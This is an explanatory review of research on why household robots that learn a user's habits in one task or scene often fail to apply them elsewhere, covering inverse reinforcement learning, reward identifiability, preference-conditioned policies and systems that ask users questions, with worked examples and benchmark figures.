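# Why robots that learn a user's habits in one task often fail to apply them in another

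## What it means for a robot to carry a habit to a new task

Personalised household robotics concerns robots that do chores the way a particular person wants. People seldom spell out their wishes in full, so many researchers have the robot watch the user at work, learn a habit and apply it later without a reminder. Robots often fail at the last step. A robot can record that someone washes fruit before cutting it and still cut unwashed fruit in another kitchen, or in the same kitchen during a different task.

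*Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes, in the appendix to its benchmark of simulated household jobs, a small example of a user who likes fruit on the bed. In the first recording, an orange and an apple go to the bed and a DVD goes to the table. In the second, set in another home, a banana and an orange go to the bed and a club sandwich to the countertop. In the third, set in a third home, a strawberry goes to the bed, a pen to the table and a textbook to the bookshelf. The test returns to the first home, which now holds a grape, a pencil and a banana.

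Llama3, an open language model from Meta that received the recordings as text, put the grape, then the pencil, then the banana on the bed. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that also worked from text, moved the two fruits and left the pencil where it was. LLaVA-Next, which worked from video, picked up the pencil and the banana but put neither down.

The recordings contain enough evidence to rule out Llama3's plan. Of the nine objects moved in them, the five fruits go to the bed and the other four objects go elsewhere. It is less clear where the pencil should go. Xu and colleagues think it belongs on the table, like the pen, but they base this on one pen in one recording, and the rule "put fruit on the bed" doesn't cover pencils.

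An *embodied agent* is a robot, real or simulated, that perceives a physical scene and acts in it. A *demonstration* is a recording of a task being done, either as video or as a list of actions. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the agent perceives, and any instruction, to its next action. A *preference* is a user's choice among several acceptable ways of doing a task, and a *habit* is a preference that shows in the user's repeated behaviour.

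Habits matter because most instructions are *underspecified*, meaning that several different plans would satisfy them. "Put these things away" leaves the location open. In Xu and colleagues' example, a robot preparing an apple must choose which apple to take, whether to wash it, how to cut it and what to serve it in. They write the robot's problem as two functions. The first takes the observed demonstrations O and returns a preference, p = f(O). The second takes the current state s and that preference and returns the next action, a = g(s, p). The preference p can be a sentence such as "put fruit on the bed", or a hidden set of numbers inside a network. Llama3's plan alone doesn't show which function went wrong. The model may have inferred the wrong rule, such as "put small things on the bed", or inferred the right rule and then planned badly.

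In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a preference from a task by saying that a preference constrains how the robot reaches a goal without changing the goal. For the task "put the mug on the table", a user might want the robot to keep clear of one area of the table, turn the handle outward, or use a coaster because the user likes to protect surfaces. The mug ends up on the table in every case. The distinction depends on how the instruction is worded. Putting a grape on the bed is one way to follow "put these things away", but if the instruction is "put the grape on the bed", the bed is part of the goal and there is no preference left to follow.

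### New objects, new scenes and new tasks

The fruit case mainly tests how the agent handles new objects. The agent has already seen the home, and the job is still putting things away, but no demonstration included a grape or a pencil. To pass, the agent has to treat the grape as another fruit.

A *scene shift* is a change of room, layout or objects between demonstration and test. New objects are strictly its mildest form, but they should be treated separately because a robot may recognise a grape as fruit and still be unable to find the bed in an unfamiliar flat. An example of the wider change is a family moving house, where the rooms and furniture differ but the fruit, the chore and the family's wishes stay the same.

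A *task shift* changes the job itself. Suppose a user always washes apples before slicing them for a salad, and then asks for a smoothie. The instruction does not mention washing and most of the later steps are new, so the robot has to work out that the habit still applies. Some task shifts stay within a *task family*, a group of tasks with the same basic structure, as when a robot goes from putting away groceries to putting away toys. Others cross into a different family, as when it goes from tidying to cooking. The robot also has to judge whether the user still wants the habit in the new task, which is mostly not in doubt when only the furniture changes. For example, someone who keeps fruit on the bed may well want it on the table when the robot serves breakfast.

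Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, sort such changes more formally. They define a task as a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a function that returns 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it does not. A change to the task is visual if the first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. Changing the plate's colour in "put carrot on plate" is purely visual. Replacing the carrot with a zucchini is all three, since the zucchini looks different, has a different name and needs a different grip.

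This definition does not include the user, which is a problem when a robot has to follow a person's habits. Two people can give the same instruction in the same kitchen and want different things. A policy that receives only the images and the instruction must treat them alike, so it cannot satisfy both. It needs some information about the person from another source.

A robot's success under one kind of change is poor evidence that it will succeed under another. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot movements. All three succeeded more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. Zhou and colleagues then separately varied the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. The models' performance looked fairly stable when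 the objects changed in colour, texture or size, but nearly collapsed when the objects' positions or the task changed.

Even the stability was misleading, because a policy that barely responds to the object will look robust when the object changes. When the experimenters replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, a model told to fetch the dressing grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle usually stood.

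*Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization* (2025) describes an experiment with 18 training tasks and 23 unseen ones. Thirteen of the unseen tasks shared some objects or motions with the training set, and ten shared neither. Vision-language-action models can often handle a known task in a new scene, but none of those tested generalised effectively to the unseen tasks. According to *Zero-WAM* (2026), more training data and larger models had not closed that gap by August 2026.

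Those experiments tested skill in general. To test preferences, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy on demonstrations of the preferred behaviour. Its preference score was 82 out of 100 in familiar layouts and 28 in new layouts with the same task and preference. Larger training sets helped with new layouts, but helped much less when the task changed as well. The prompt also stated the preference in words, so the policy did not have to infer it, as a robot in a home would.

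### Scoring the result

*Task success* is the share of runs in which the robot reaches the stated goal by any method. *Preference following* is the share of runs in which it does the job the way the user wanted. Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, measure the two separately over the same runs, so a run can count toward one but not the other.

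Li and colleagues use a graded version of preference following. Each run earns 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1 for how well it met the preference, a run that fails the task earns 0, and the final score is the average. A score of 25% could mean that the robot fully met the preference in a quarter of its runs and earned 0 in the rest, or that it earned 1/4 in every run.

*Preference inference accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model names the right preference after seeing the demonstrations and before taking any action. How good a score is depends heavily on the number of options. Hong and colleagues ask a question with two answers, such as whether the robot grasped the object low or high, so guessing scores 50%. Xu and colleagues have the model choose from a list of all possible preferences, and their benchmark defines 290. An accuracy of 60% would be weak in the first setting but respectable in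 the second.

*Edit distance*, also known as Levenshtein distance, compares the robot's plan with a correct one. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one action sequence into the other, with each action counted as a single unit. The fruit case is short enough to work by hand. Take as correct a plan of twelve actions, four per object, that puts the grape on the bed, then the pencil on the table, then the banana on the bed. Llama3's plan also has twelve actions, and its steps for the grape and the banana match exactly. That leaves the pencil:

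| Correct plan | Llama3's plan | Edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| move to pencil | move to pencil | none |
| pick up pencil | pick up pencil | none |
| move to table with pencil | move to bed with pencil | substitution |
| place pencil on table | place pencil on bed | substitution |

Llama3's plan has a distance of 2. GPT-4.1's plan has no pencil steps, so it needs four insertions and its distance is 4. Llama3 did better by this measure, although Xu and colleagues judge GPT-4.1 to have understood the preference better. If the correct plan leaves the pencil alone, GPT-4.1 does better, with a distance of 0 to Llama3's 4.

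Edit distance also counts differences in order. A robot that dealt with the banana first, then the pencil, then the grape would leave every object exactly where the user wanted it, but its distance from the twelve-action plan would be 8. Edit distance is useful for comparing models over thousands of cases, but it measures resemblance to one particular plan, and a user who only cares where the fruit ends up would not notice most of the differences it counts. The distance also has to be judged relative to the length of the plan. Correct plans for jobs of this kind average about 16 actions in Xu and colleagues' test set, so a distance of 15 means that almost nothing matched.

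### Full marks for the task, none for the user

Before any training on preferences, π0.5 completed almost all the tasks Li and colleagues gave it but took no account of how they asked for them to be done. When they specified how to handle an object, such as picking it up by the handle, it completed every task but had a preference score of 25%. When they specified the arm's path, such as keeping away from the stove, it completed 97.5% of the tasks and scored 24%.

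Results look different for a third group of preferences, which decide which object to take or where to put it, as with a user who prefers red objects or dairy products. Here π0.5 got 19% for both task success and preference satisfaction. It probably took the user into account as much as before, but in these tasks a wrong choice of object likely counts as failing the task, so ignoring the user's preference lowers both scores. A high success rate can therefore reflect how the experimenters separated task from preference as much as how the robot behaved.

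Hong and colleagues found a milder version of the gap. A policy they fine-tuned on new tasks in the ordinary way succeeded in 88% of runs but followed the user's preference in 59%, only nine percentage points above what a robot would score by ignoring the preference. Each test had two styles, requested equally often, so a robot that always grasped low would match the request half the time.

A robot can succeed at a task without using the instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies that each succeeded at least 98% of the time on a set of LIBERO tasks. They then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. The policies still went for the old object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in at most 13%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the training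 data, in which a given scene nearly always comes with the same task, so a policy can do well by recognising the scene.

A user's habits can be ambiguous in the same way. If a robot only sees its user wash fruit in one kitchen, the rules "wash fruit when this person is cooking" and "wash fruit at this sink" fit the demonstrations equally well, and no test in that kitchen can distinguish them.

Researchers have taken three positions on whether and how a robot should carry a habit to a new task. The first is that the robot should infer the preference behind the behaviour, state it explicitly and plan each new task from that statement. The second is that engineers should train a policy that takes the preference as an input, alongside the camera images and the instruction, and learns how to act on it. The third is that many habits apply only to the task in which the user showed them, so a robot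 should not assume they hold elsewhere.

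## The case for learning the preference behind the behaviour

A list of actions is specific to the task in which the user performed it. "Carry the apple to the sink, rinse it, carry it back, slice it" is little help in a kitchen where the sink is in the next room, and it covers only a small part of making a smoothie. But the preference behind those actions, that fruit should be clean before anyone cuts it, applies in both cases. A robot that has learned this preference can score plans it has never been shown and carry out the best one. On this view, the robot should first use the demonstrations to work out the preference.

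The idea comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores states or outcomes by how much the user values them, and the agent learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

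In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng used inverse reinforcement learning to learn from demonstrations, with highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and much else, and copying the driver's exact movements would fail because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng note that the whole field of reinforcement learning starts from the assumption that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the more modest claim that a learned reward can be used unchanged if the new agent has the same environment and goals, and is still a useful basis if the two agents differ mildly.

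### Scoring plans by features that many tasks share

Abbeel and Ng write the reward of a state s as R(s) = w · φ(s). Here φ(s) is a list of *features*, numbers that describe the state, and w is a list of *weights*, one for each feature, that express how much the user cares about it. The dot means that the robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. A plan passes through many states, and because the formula is linear, the plan's total score is simply the weights times the plan's feature totals. (Abbeel and Ng also count later rewards for less than earlier ones, which the example below ignores.)

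Suppose a robot describes every plan by two features. The first is "washed before cutting", which is 1 if the plan includes washing and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the number of actions. The user's weights are (2, −0.5), so washing adds two points and each action subtracts half a point. In the user's own kitchen, washing and then cutting takes two actions and scores 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. Cutting alone takes one action and scores −0.5, so the user washes first.

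Suppose the user moves to a kitchen where the sink is further away, so the plan with washing takes four actions. That plan scores 2 − 2 = 0 and cutting alone still scores −0.5, so the user still washes. The memorised sequence "wash, cut" leaves out the two extra steps, but a robot that has learned the weights can plan them.

The weights also predict when the user will drop the habit. If washing made the plan six actions long, the plan would score −1, and this user would cut the fruit unwashed. A copied sequence contains no information about that limit. Because the same two features describe a fruit salad, a smoothie or a packed lunch, the robot can use one pair of weights for all three.

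The weights are one form that the preference p in Xu and colleagues' notation can take. The choice of features matters a great deal, because a habit can carry over only through features that the new task also has. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) tried such weights with real people in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, using features such as physical effort that exist in any assembly job.

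### Many rewards fit the same habit

A real robot does not start with the weights. It sees the user wash fruit and has to work backwards, and many different weights lead to the same behaviour. Suppose it settles on (1, −0.5), so that washing is worth one point instead of two:

| Kitchen | Plan | Actions | Score with (2, −0.5) | Score with (1, −0.5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | wash, then cut | 2 | 1 | 0 |
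| First | cut only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | wash, then cut | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| Second | cut only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both pairs of weights predict washing in the first kitchen, but their predictions differ in the second. There, a robot with the wrong pair would skip a step the user wants, even though its weights fit every demonstration perfectly.

The two sets of weights differ in how many extra actions the user will accept in order to wash. The limit is four with weights of (2, −0.5) and two with (1, −0.5). Washing adds only one action in the first kitchen, so the demonstrations there show only that the limit is above one. In the second kitchen it adds three, so a user with the first set of weights would wash and a user with the second would not.

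Ng and Russell called this problem *degeneracy*. Amin and Singh write in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that infinitely many reward functions may fit a given policy in a fixed environment. One of them gives every outcome the same score, so any behaviour counts as optimal.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose, as a rule of thumb, the reward that most sharply separates the user's behaviour from the alternatives. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm applies a similar rule repeatedly. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the user outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when the margin is close to zero.

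In the fruit example, the algorithm can match the user's behaviour but learn the wrong preference. The user's feature totals in the first kitchen are (1, 2), for one washing and two actions, and the totals for cutting alone are (0, 1). If these are the only two plans and the algorithm starts from cutting alone, the widest margin comes from weights in the direction of the difference, (1, 1). The best plan under those weights is to wash and then cut, which matches the user, so the algorithm stops. The robot washes fruit as the user does, but its weights imply that the user enjoys extra work, so it would look for the longest recipe if asked for a smoothie.

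Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the true reward, but they prove that a robot whose feature totals match the user's will score as well as the user, whatever the true weights are. That is a strong guarantee in the kitchen where the user gave the demonstrations. But in the second kitchen no plan has totals of (1, 2), so the robot needs the weights to choose between (1, 4) and (0, 1).

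Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling both weights changes no decision, at least for a user who always picks the higher score. *Reward shaping* is also harmless. An engineer gives every state s a number Υ(s), called a potential, and adds γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′, where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding this term leaves the best policies the same in every environment, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

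Shaping is no longer harmless if the robot records the shaped reward imprecisely. Suppose the user gets two points when clean fruit is cut. Shaping can move those points to when the fruit goes from dirty to clean, without changing the total. But a robot that stores rewards by state and action would record two points for washing dirty fruit, whether or not it comes out clean. This makes no difference in a kitchen where washing always works, but if the tap is dry, the fruit stays dirty, every attempt earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 points, and the robot keeps trying to wash the fruit indefinitely.

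Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much remains unknown. They model the user as someone who usually takes the better option but sometimes takes a worse one, and does so less often as the gap in value grows. (The technical name is an *entropy-regularised* agent.) They assume that the robot has watched for so long that it knows the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. Even then, every reward of the following form explains the behaviour perfectly:

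f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

T(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′, the sum runs over all possible next states, and λ measures how random the user's choices are. v gives the value of being in each state, counting everything that may follow. The observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives a different reward that produces the same behaviour.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. In a kitchen with 10 states and 3 actions, the reward has 30 numbers, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the user's behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 of the reward's numbers undetermined. A robot that only observes the user cannot separate how much they like an action from how much they like where it leads, which is the confusion behind the dry tap.

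### Watching the user in different settings

The robot can narrow the possibilities by watching the same user in several settings, but the settings have to differ in how many extra actions the habit requires. If the user also washes fruit in the second kitchen, their limit must be above three extra actions, which rules out (1, −0.5). If they stop washing when it adds five actions, the limit is below five. A third kitchen where washing adds one action would give the robot no new information, however many demonstrations it saw there.

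The robot can learn more from a user who is not perfectly consistent. Suppose λ = 1 in Cao and colleagues' model and washing is a single choice between two plans. With weights of (2, −0.5), the plans' scores in the first kitchen differ by 1.5, and the user washes about 82% of the time. With weights of (1, −0.5), they differ by 0.5, and the user washes about 62% of the time. The robot can therefore learn something from how often the user washes that it could not learn from a single demonstration.

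The robot still needs a second kitchen to work out the two weights. In the first kitchen, a gap of 1.5 means that the weights add up to 1.5, which is true of both (2, −0.5) and (1.75, −0.25). In the second, washing adds three actions, so the gap is the washing weight plus three times the action weight. If the user washes 62% of the time there, that gap is 0.5, and only (2, −0.5) fits both kitchens.

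Cao and colleagues prove that if the robot knows the user's policy in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, or under two different discount rates, then at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant added everywhere. The constant doesn't matter in their setting, because the agent acts forever and receives it whatever it does. Amin and Singh had earlier found that observing behaviour in well-chosen environments is enough to identify, up to scale and a constant, a reward that depends only on states.

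Making the reward depend only on the state, and not on the action, also helps. A robot rewarded for the state "clean fruit on the board" would earn nothing for going through the motions of washing under the dry tap. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such rewards are identifiable, generalising work that Fu and colleagues published in 2018.

These proofs assume that the robot knows the user's policy exactly, but in practice it has only a finite number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows why this matters with a small example. An expert prefers one of two states. In the first environment the expert's actions have no effect on which state comes next, and in the second they have almost none. The formal condition for identifying the reward holds because the effect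 in the second environment is not exactly zero. But the expert would behave in nearly the same way whichever state they preferred, so a learner could infer the exact opposite of the true reward and still explain the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly. A policy based on that reward does very badly in a third environment, where actions do affect which state comes next.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. If a robot's learned reward closely enough explains demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments, it will work about as well as the true reward in any other environment. With demonstrations from a single environment, they can guarantee this only for small changes. They tested the theory in a gridworld, a simulated board of squares. For a household robot, demonstrations in two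 nearly identical kitchens are probably not much better than demonstrations in one.

All of these theorems keep the states, actions and reward the same, and change only what the actions lead to or how far ahead the agent looks. That fits some scene shifts fairly well, such as a sink that is further away, but not a task shift from slicing to blending, which brings in new objects and actions. For that kind of shift, the argument depends on the choice of features and on the assumption that the user still wants the same thing, neither of which the proofs support.

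The robot also needs a correct model of how preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the true relationship is too complex for any simple model to capture fully. In the fruit example, the robot assumed that λ was 1. A more consistent user, with λ = 1/3 and weights of (1, −0.5), would also wash 82% of the time in the first kitchen. The robot would mistake this user's consistency for a stronger preference and predict washing 62% of the time in the second kitchen, when the true figure is 18%.

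### Asking the user

Most people have one kitchen, and few would rearrange it to help a robot learn, so asking a question is easier. The answer to "Would you still wash the fruit if it took three more steps?" is enough to distinguish (2, −0.5) from (1, −0.5). A robot could ask hundreds of questions, but a user will tolerate only a few, so the robot has to choose them well.

*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that infers a user's preferences and puts groceries into a fridge accordingly. After two demonstrations, a language model writes five candidate preferences consistent with what the user did, and the system treats them as equally likely. It then makes a plan for each. If one plan would do nearly as well under every candidate as the best plan for that candidate, the system can act without knowing which candidate is right, so it asks no further questions.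 Otherwise it asks the user a yes-or-no question.

The language model proposes several questions for each pair of candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest expected *information gain*, the one that should reduce its uncertainty most. With five equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is 2.32 bits. If the answers are reliable, a question that splits the candidates two against three leaves 1.35 bits on average, and one that splits them one against four leaves 1.6, so the system would ask the first. After each answer, it updates the probabilities and checks again whether it can stop.

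Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated cases, with a language model playing the user. They counted an inferred preference as correct if the plan made from it fully satisfied the user's true preference in a new arrangement of the fridge. APRICOT was correct in 58% of cases and asked 2.15 questions on average. A language model that summarised the demonstrations without asking questions was correct in 35%.

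Asking questions was not enough by itself. A language model that decided on its own what to ask and when to stop asked between seven and eight questions per case and reached only 39%. It tended to work through the grocery categories one at a time. When the demonstrations always showed a category in the same place, the version that never asked did as well as the interactive ones, so the benefit of asking came from the ambiguous cases.

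Wang and colleagues assume that one of the five candidates is equivalent to the true preference. If the user in the fruit example only washes fruit with an edible peel, a robot choosing between two washing weights can ask any number of questions without discovering this. The trials on a real robot don't resolve this problem. In the most crowded fridges, the robot placed 89% of objects according to the preference that APRICOT had inferred, which might not have been the user's.

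*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) uses no demonstrations. Its robot, a language model in a text-only simulated home, receives a request such as "prepare omelet for breakfast" and can ask the user a question before any action. The benchmark has 8 breakfast tasks and 16 simulated users, and on average 5.5 of a user's preferences apply to a task. Some preferences concern ingredients, and others concern the order of the work or where to serve the food.

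Patel and colleagues use a method called Reflection-DPO to train the robot to ask questions. It uses a "teacher", a language model that has the list of the user's preferences, and a "student" that does not. The student attempts the task, and at each step the teacher proposes its own action. When they disagree, the student suggests a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. For example, if the teacher proposes putting almonds on the cereal, the student might ask about toppings.

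Language models readily produce pointless questions, so Patel and colleagues measure each one's usefulness as the rise in the probability that the student gives to the teacher's action:

Δq = P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history)

If the rise is large enough, the question becomes the preferred move in the training data and the student's original action becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the teacher's action becomes the preferred move, unless the student assigns it too low a probability, in which case the method discards the example. Direct preference optimisation, the "DPO" in the name, then trains the student to favour the preferred moves over the rejected ones.

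They tested the result with users who had played no part in the training:

| Method | Preferences met | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct (reasons in text before acting) | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Has the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 0 |

Reflection-DPO met 6.1 percentage points more of the preferences than ReAct but asked about seven more questions. Few people would answer nine or ten questions every time they wanted breakfast. The training did not penalize questions, which probably explains some of the excess. Asking before every action helped more, but the model wasted many of its questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

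The student has to learn to ask about the user's preferences. When Patel and colleagues trained it on the teacher's actions alone, it met only 16.5% of preferences, far fewer than a model that never asked met. It had learned to act as if it had the list of preferences, but it had no way to find out what they were.

Even a robot with the full list of preferences met only about two-thirds of them, partly because it left out steps, such as buttering the toast after fetching the butter. ADAPT also doesn't test whether a robot can apply a habit learned in one task to another, because the robot starts each task afresh. Patel and colleagues leave using earlier conversations to future work. If a robot could remember from making cereal on Monday that the user avoids dairy, it would have one less question to ask when making coffee on Tuesday.

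*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's answers for later. Its system shares the user's view through smart glasses and asks about objects as the user handles them. For each object, the system looks up household jobs in a catalogue, keeps those the robot can do, and uses a language model to work out which personal facts would affect how the robot did them. It removes the facts it already has and scores each missing one as V = R × U, where R is the fact's relevance to what the user is doing and U is its usefulness for later help, both from 0 to 2. Because the scores are multiplied, the system never asks about a fact that scores 0 on either. When someone drinks from a cup that is new to the system, "What do you usually drink from this cup?" can score the maximum of 4.

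Under this rule, the robot chooses questions for their use in future tasks, whereas APRICOT and ADAPT choose questions that help with the task at hand. However, the facts it collects concern particular objects. "This is my coffee mug" will help whenever the robot needs that mug, but it is much narrower than a weight on washing fruit.

Hu and colleagues compared three ways of teaching a robot with 18 people, who each put away three sets of five objects in a simulated home. The participants decided for themselves what to tell the robot in one round, answered its questions after they had put the objects away in another, and answered questions while they worked in a third. On a seven-point scale, the burden of keeping track of what the robot still had to learn was 4.67 when people led the teaching and 2.72 when the robot used EgoAsk to ask questions during the work. One participant said the questions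 brought up habits they would not have mentioned on their own.

Timing also mattered. On average, participants rated their need to think back to what they had been doing at 5.33 when the questions came after the work and 3.56 when they came during it, although this rests on a single questionnaire item. There was weak evidence that questions during the work interrupted people more. Overall workload was about the same in all three conditions, and 11 of the 18 participants ranked EgoAsk first. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the robot gave better help afterwards.

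## The case for policies that take the preference as an input

A robot that states a preference and then plans from the statement is limited to the features or candidate sentences it has been given. Some researchers therefore skip the statement and train one policy on many people's ways of doing things, with an extra input that indicates whose way to follow. The input can be a demonstration, a list of numbers or a phrase, and the network's internal representation of it doesn't have to be readable by people.

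Suppose half the people in the training data put mugs in the top rack of a dishwasher and half put them in the bottom rack. A policy that cannot tell the two groups apart, and picks a rack at random for each of ten mugs, will put them all in the same rack about once in 500 runs, so it will almost never satisfy anyone. A policy with an input that separates the groups can satisfy both. In Xu and colleagues' notation, there is still a preference p = f(O) and an action a = g(s, p), but engineers train f and g together. Because p only has to be useful for choosing actions, it can include details that users would struggle to describe.

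### A demonstration as the prompt

Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers are Adaptable Task Planners*, built an early policy of this kind for loading a simulated dishwasher. A *prompt encoder* compresses one complete demonstration, about 30 steps long, into a fixed set of 50 vectors. The policy receives those vectors and the current scene, which describes each object by its position, size and time step. It chooses an object and then a place to put it, each time taking the candidate that best matches its own output, and a separate controller moves the arm. For a new user, the robot records one demonstration and passes it through the encoder, without changing the network's parameters, the numbers set by training.

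The encoder learns to keep the preference and drop the rest because of how Jain and colleagues pair the training data. They use one session by a simulated user as the prompt and train the network to predict the actions in all of that user's sessions. Because the dishes and their positions vary, information about where a particular bowl stood is little help, but the order in which the user filled the racks helps every time. With 100 sessions for each of seven preferences, the pairing produces 70,000 combinations and about 2.1 million actions to predict. The method requires knowing which sessions share a preference, which could be a problem in a home where the same person loads the dishwasher carefully on Sundays and hastily on Mondays.

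Each preference specifies which rack to load first, which dishes go in each rack and in what order. The researchers count 2 × 7! = 10,080 possible preferences for seven kinds of dish. They used seven of these preferences for training and five for testing. They scored the results by *packing efficiency*, which compares the number of dishes in each rack with the number an expert with the same preference would put there. A robot that follows the wrong preference scores 0, even if it fills the dishwasher.

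| Test | Packing efficiency |
| --- | --- |
| Preferences from training | 0.62 |
| New preferences | 0.54 |
| New numbers of dishes | 0.34 |

A competing network scored 0.34 on the first test, even though it received the correct preference as a label.

A new preference lowered the score by 0.08, and a new number of dishes lowered it by 0.28. The training sessions allowed six or seven dishes per rack, so when there were only three or four, the policy closed the dishwasher too early. The rule "cups on top, plates below" is the same for any number of dishes, but the policy seems to have learned it together with the usual length of the job.

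The result on new preferences is encouraging but narrow. All twelve preferences combine the same few choices, and training on more than four of them brought little further improvement. The policy had probably learned to read the racks and the order from the prompt, which would not help with a different kind of preference, such as leaving gaps between glasses. The prompt can also lack information. If the user loaded no large plates in the demonstration, the vectors cannot show where large plates go, just as the recordings in the fruit example left the pencil's place unclear.

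Jain and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot arm that sorted four dishes into two drawers. It made no mistakes in one run and scored 75% in the other, when the vision system mistook a bowl for a plate. Every experiment involved loading dishes, so the results cover new users and new scenes but not new tasks.

### One policy, many sets of weights

The input can also be readable by a person. In *Promptable Behaviors* (2024), Hwang, Weihs and colleagues trained a simulated robot to find objects in houses while balancing five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects, and safety, which mainly means avoiding collisions. A user's preference is a list of weights, one per objective, that add up to 1. In a simpler version with only time, exploration and safety, in that order, a parent with a sleeping child might have weights of (0, 0.3, 0.7),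 and someone in a hurry might have (1, 0, 0).

The reward at each step is w · r, where w lists the weights on the objectives and r lists their scores. This is the same form as Abbeel and Ng's reward. Unlike Abbeel and Ng, Hwang and colleagues draw new random weights for every practice run and give them to the policy as input, so it learns how to behave under any mixture. After training, changing the weights changes the behaviour with no further training or planning.

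They tested the policy in houses it had not seen, giving one objective four times the weight of each of the others. These are some of the results, with the last two columns on a normalised scale:

| Priority | Found the object | Average steps | Exploration | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 86 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Time | 56% | 52 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Exploration | 68% | 159 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
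| Safety | 50% | 52 | 0.08 | 0.83 |

The weights clearly affect how the robot behaves. In some cases, a single policy also performed better than several specialised ones. When Hwang and colleagues trained a separate policy to favour exploration, it found the object only 20% of the time.

But the safety setting raised the safety score only slightly, and the robot found the object less often. It also stopped after 52 steps on average, compared with 86 when nothing had priority. It may have avoided some collisions simply by giving up sooner, which the parent of a sleeping child probably wouldn't want.

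The robot still has to find out the user's weights. Hwang and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and search for the weights that would make it most likely to take the same actions as a demonstration. Because there are at most five weights, one demonstration is enough to produce an estimate. The estimated weights had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to weights chosen by experts, where 1 means identical proportions. Lists of positive numbers tend to score high on this measure anyway, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Equal weights would score 0.8 against a user who gives one objective four times the weight of each of the others.

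Comparisons worked better, with the similarity reaching 0.94 after users had compared 25 pairs of groups, each containing two recordings. Weights that ChatGPT derived from a spoken-style request reached 0.61 at best. Five people then chose which of two recordings better suited a given scenario. They picked the intended one 65% of the time when the weights came from group comparisons, 60% when they came from language and 56% when they came from a demonstration. Guessing would give 50%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several similar sets of weights can produce the same demonstration. This is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell described, and training a policy to accept weights does not remove it.

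The weights for time, exploration and safety mean the same thing in any navigation task. But Hwang and colleagues trained separate policies for finding objects and for moving far from the starting point, and they did not test whether weights inferred in one task suited the user in the other.

### Detail that a sentence drops

"Wipe the table gently" doesn't specify how hard to press, and "a bit more firmly than before" depends on what happened before. In *π0.7*, a paper on Physical Intelligence's robot policy of the same name, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) write that some details, such as how a cleanly folded t-shirt looks, "might simply be hard to express with language alone". They therefore give the policy pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, as well as text and labels for speed and quality.

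In *TacStyle*, Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on wiping a table in simulation and folding a t-shirt with a real arm. Their encoder reduces each demonstration to a single number, z. Training makes the gap between two demonstrations' numbers proportional to the difference between their movements, so a number halfway along the scale should produce pressure roughly midway between the two extremes. The policy takes z as an input. When a user asks for a firmer wipe, a language model picks a new z, given only the request, the current value and what the two ends of the scale mean.

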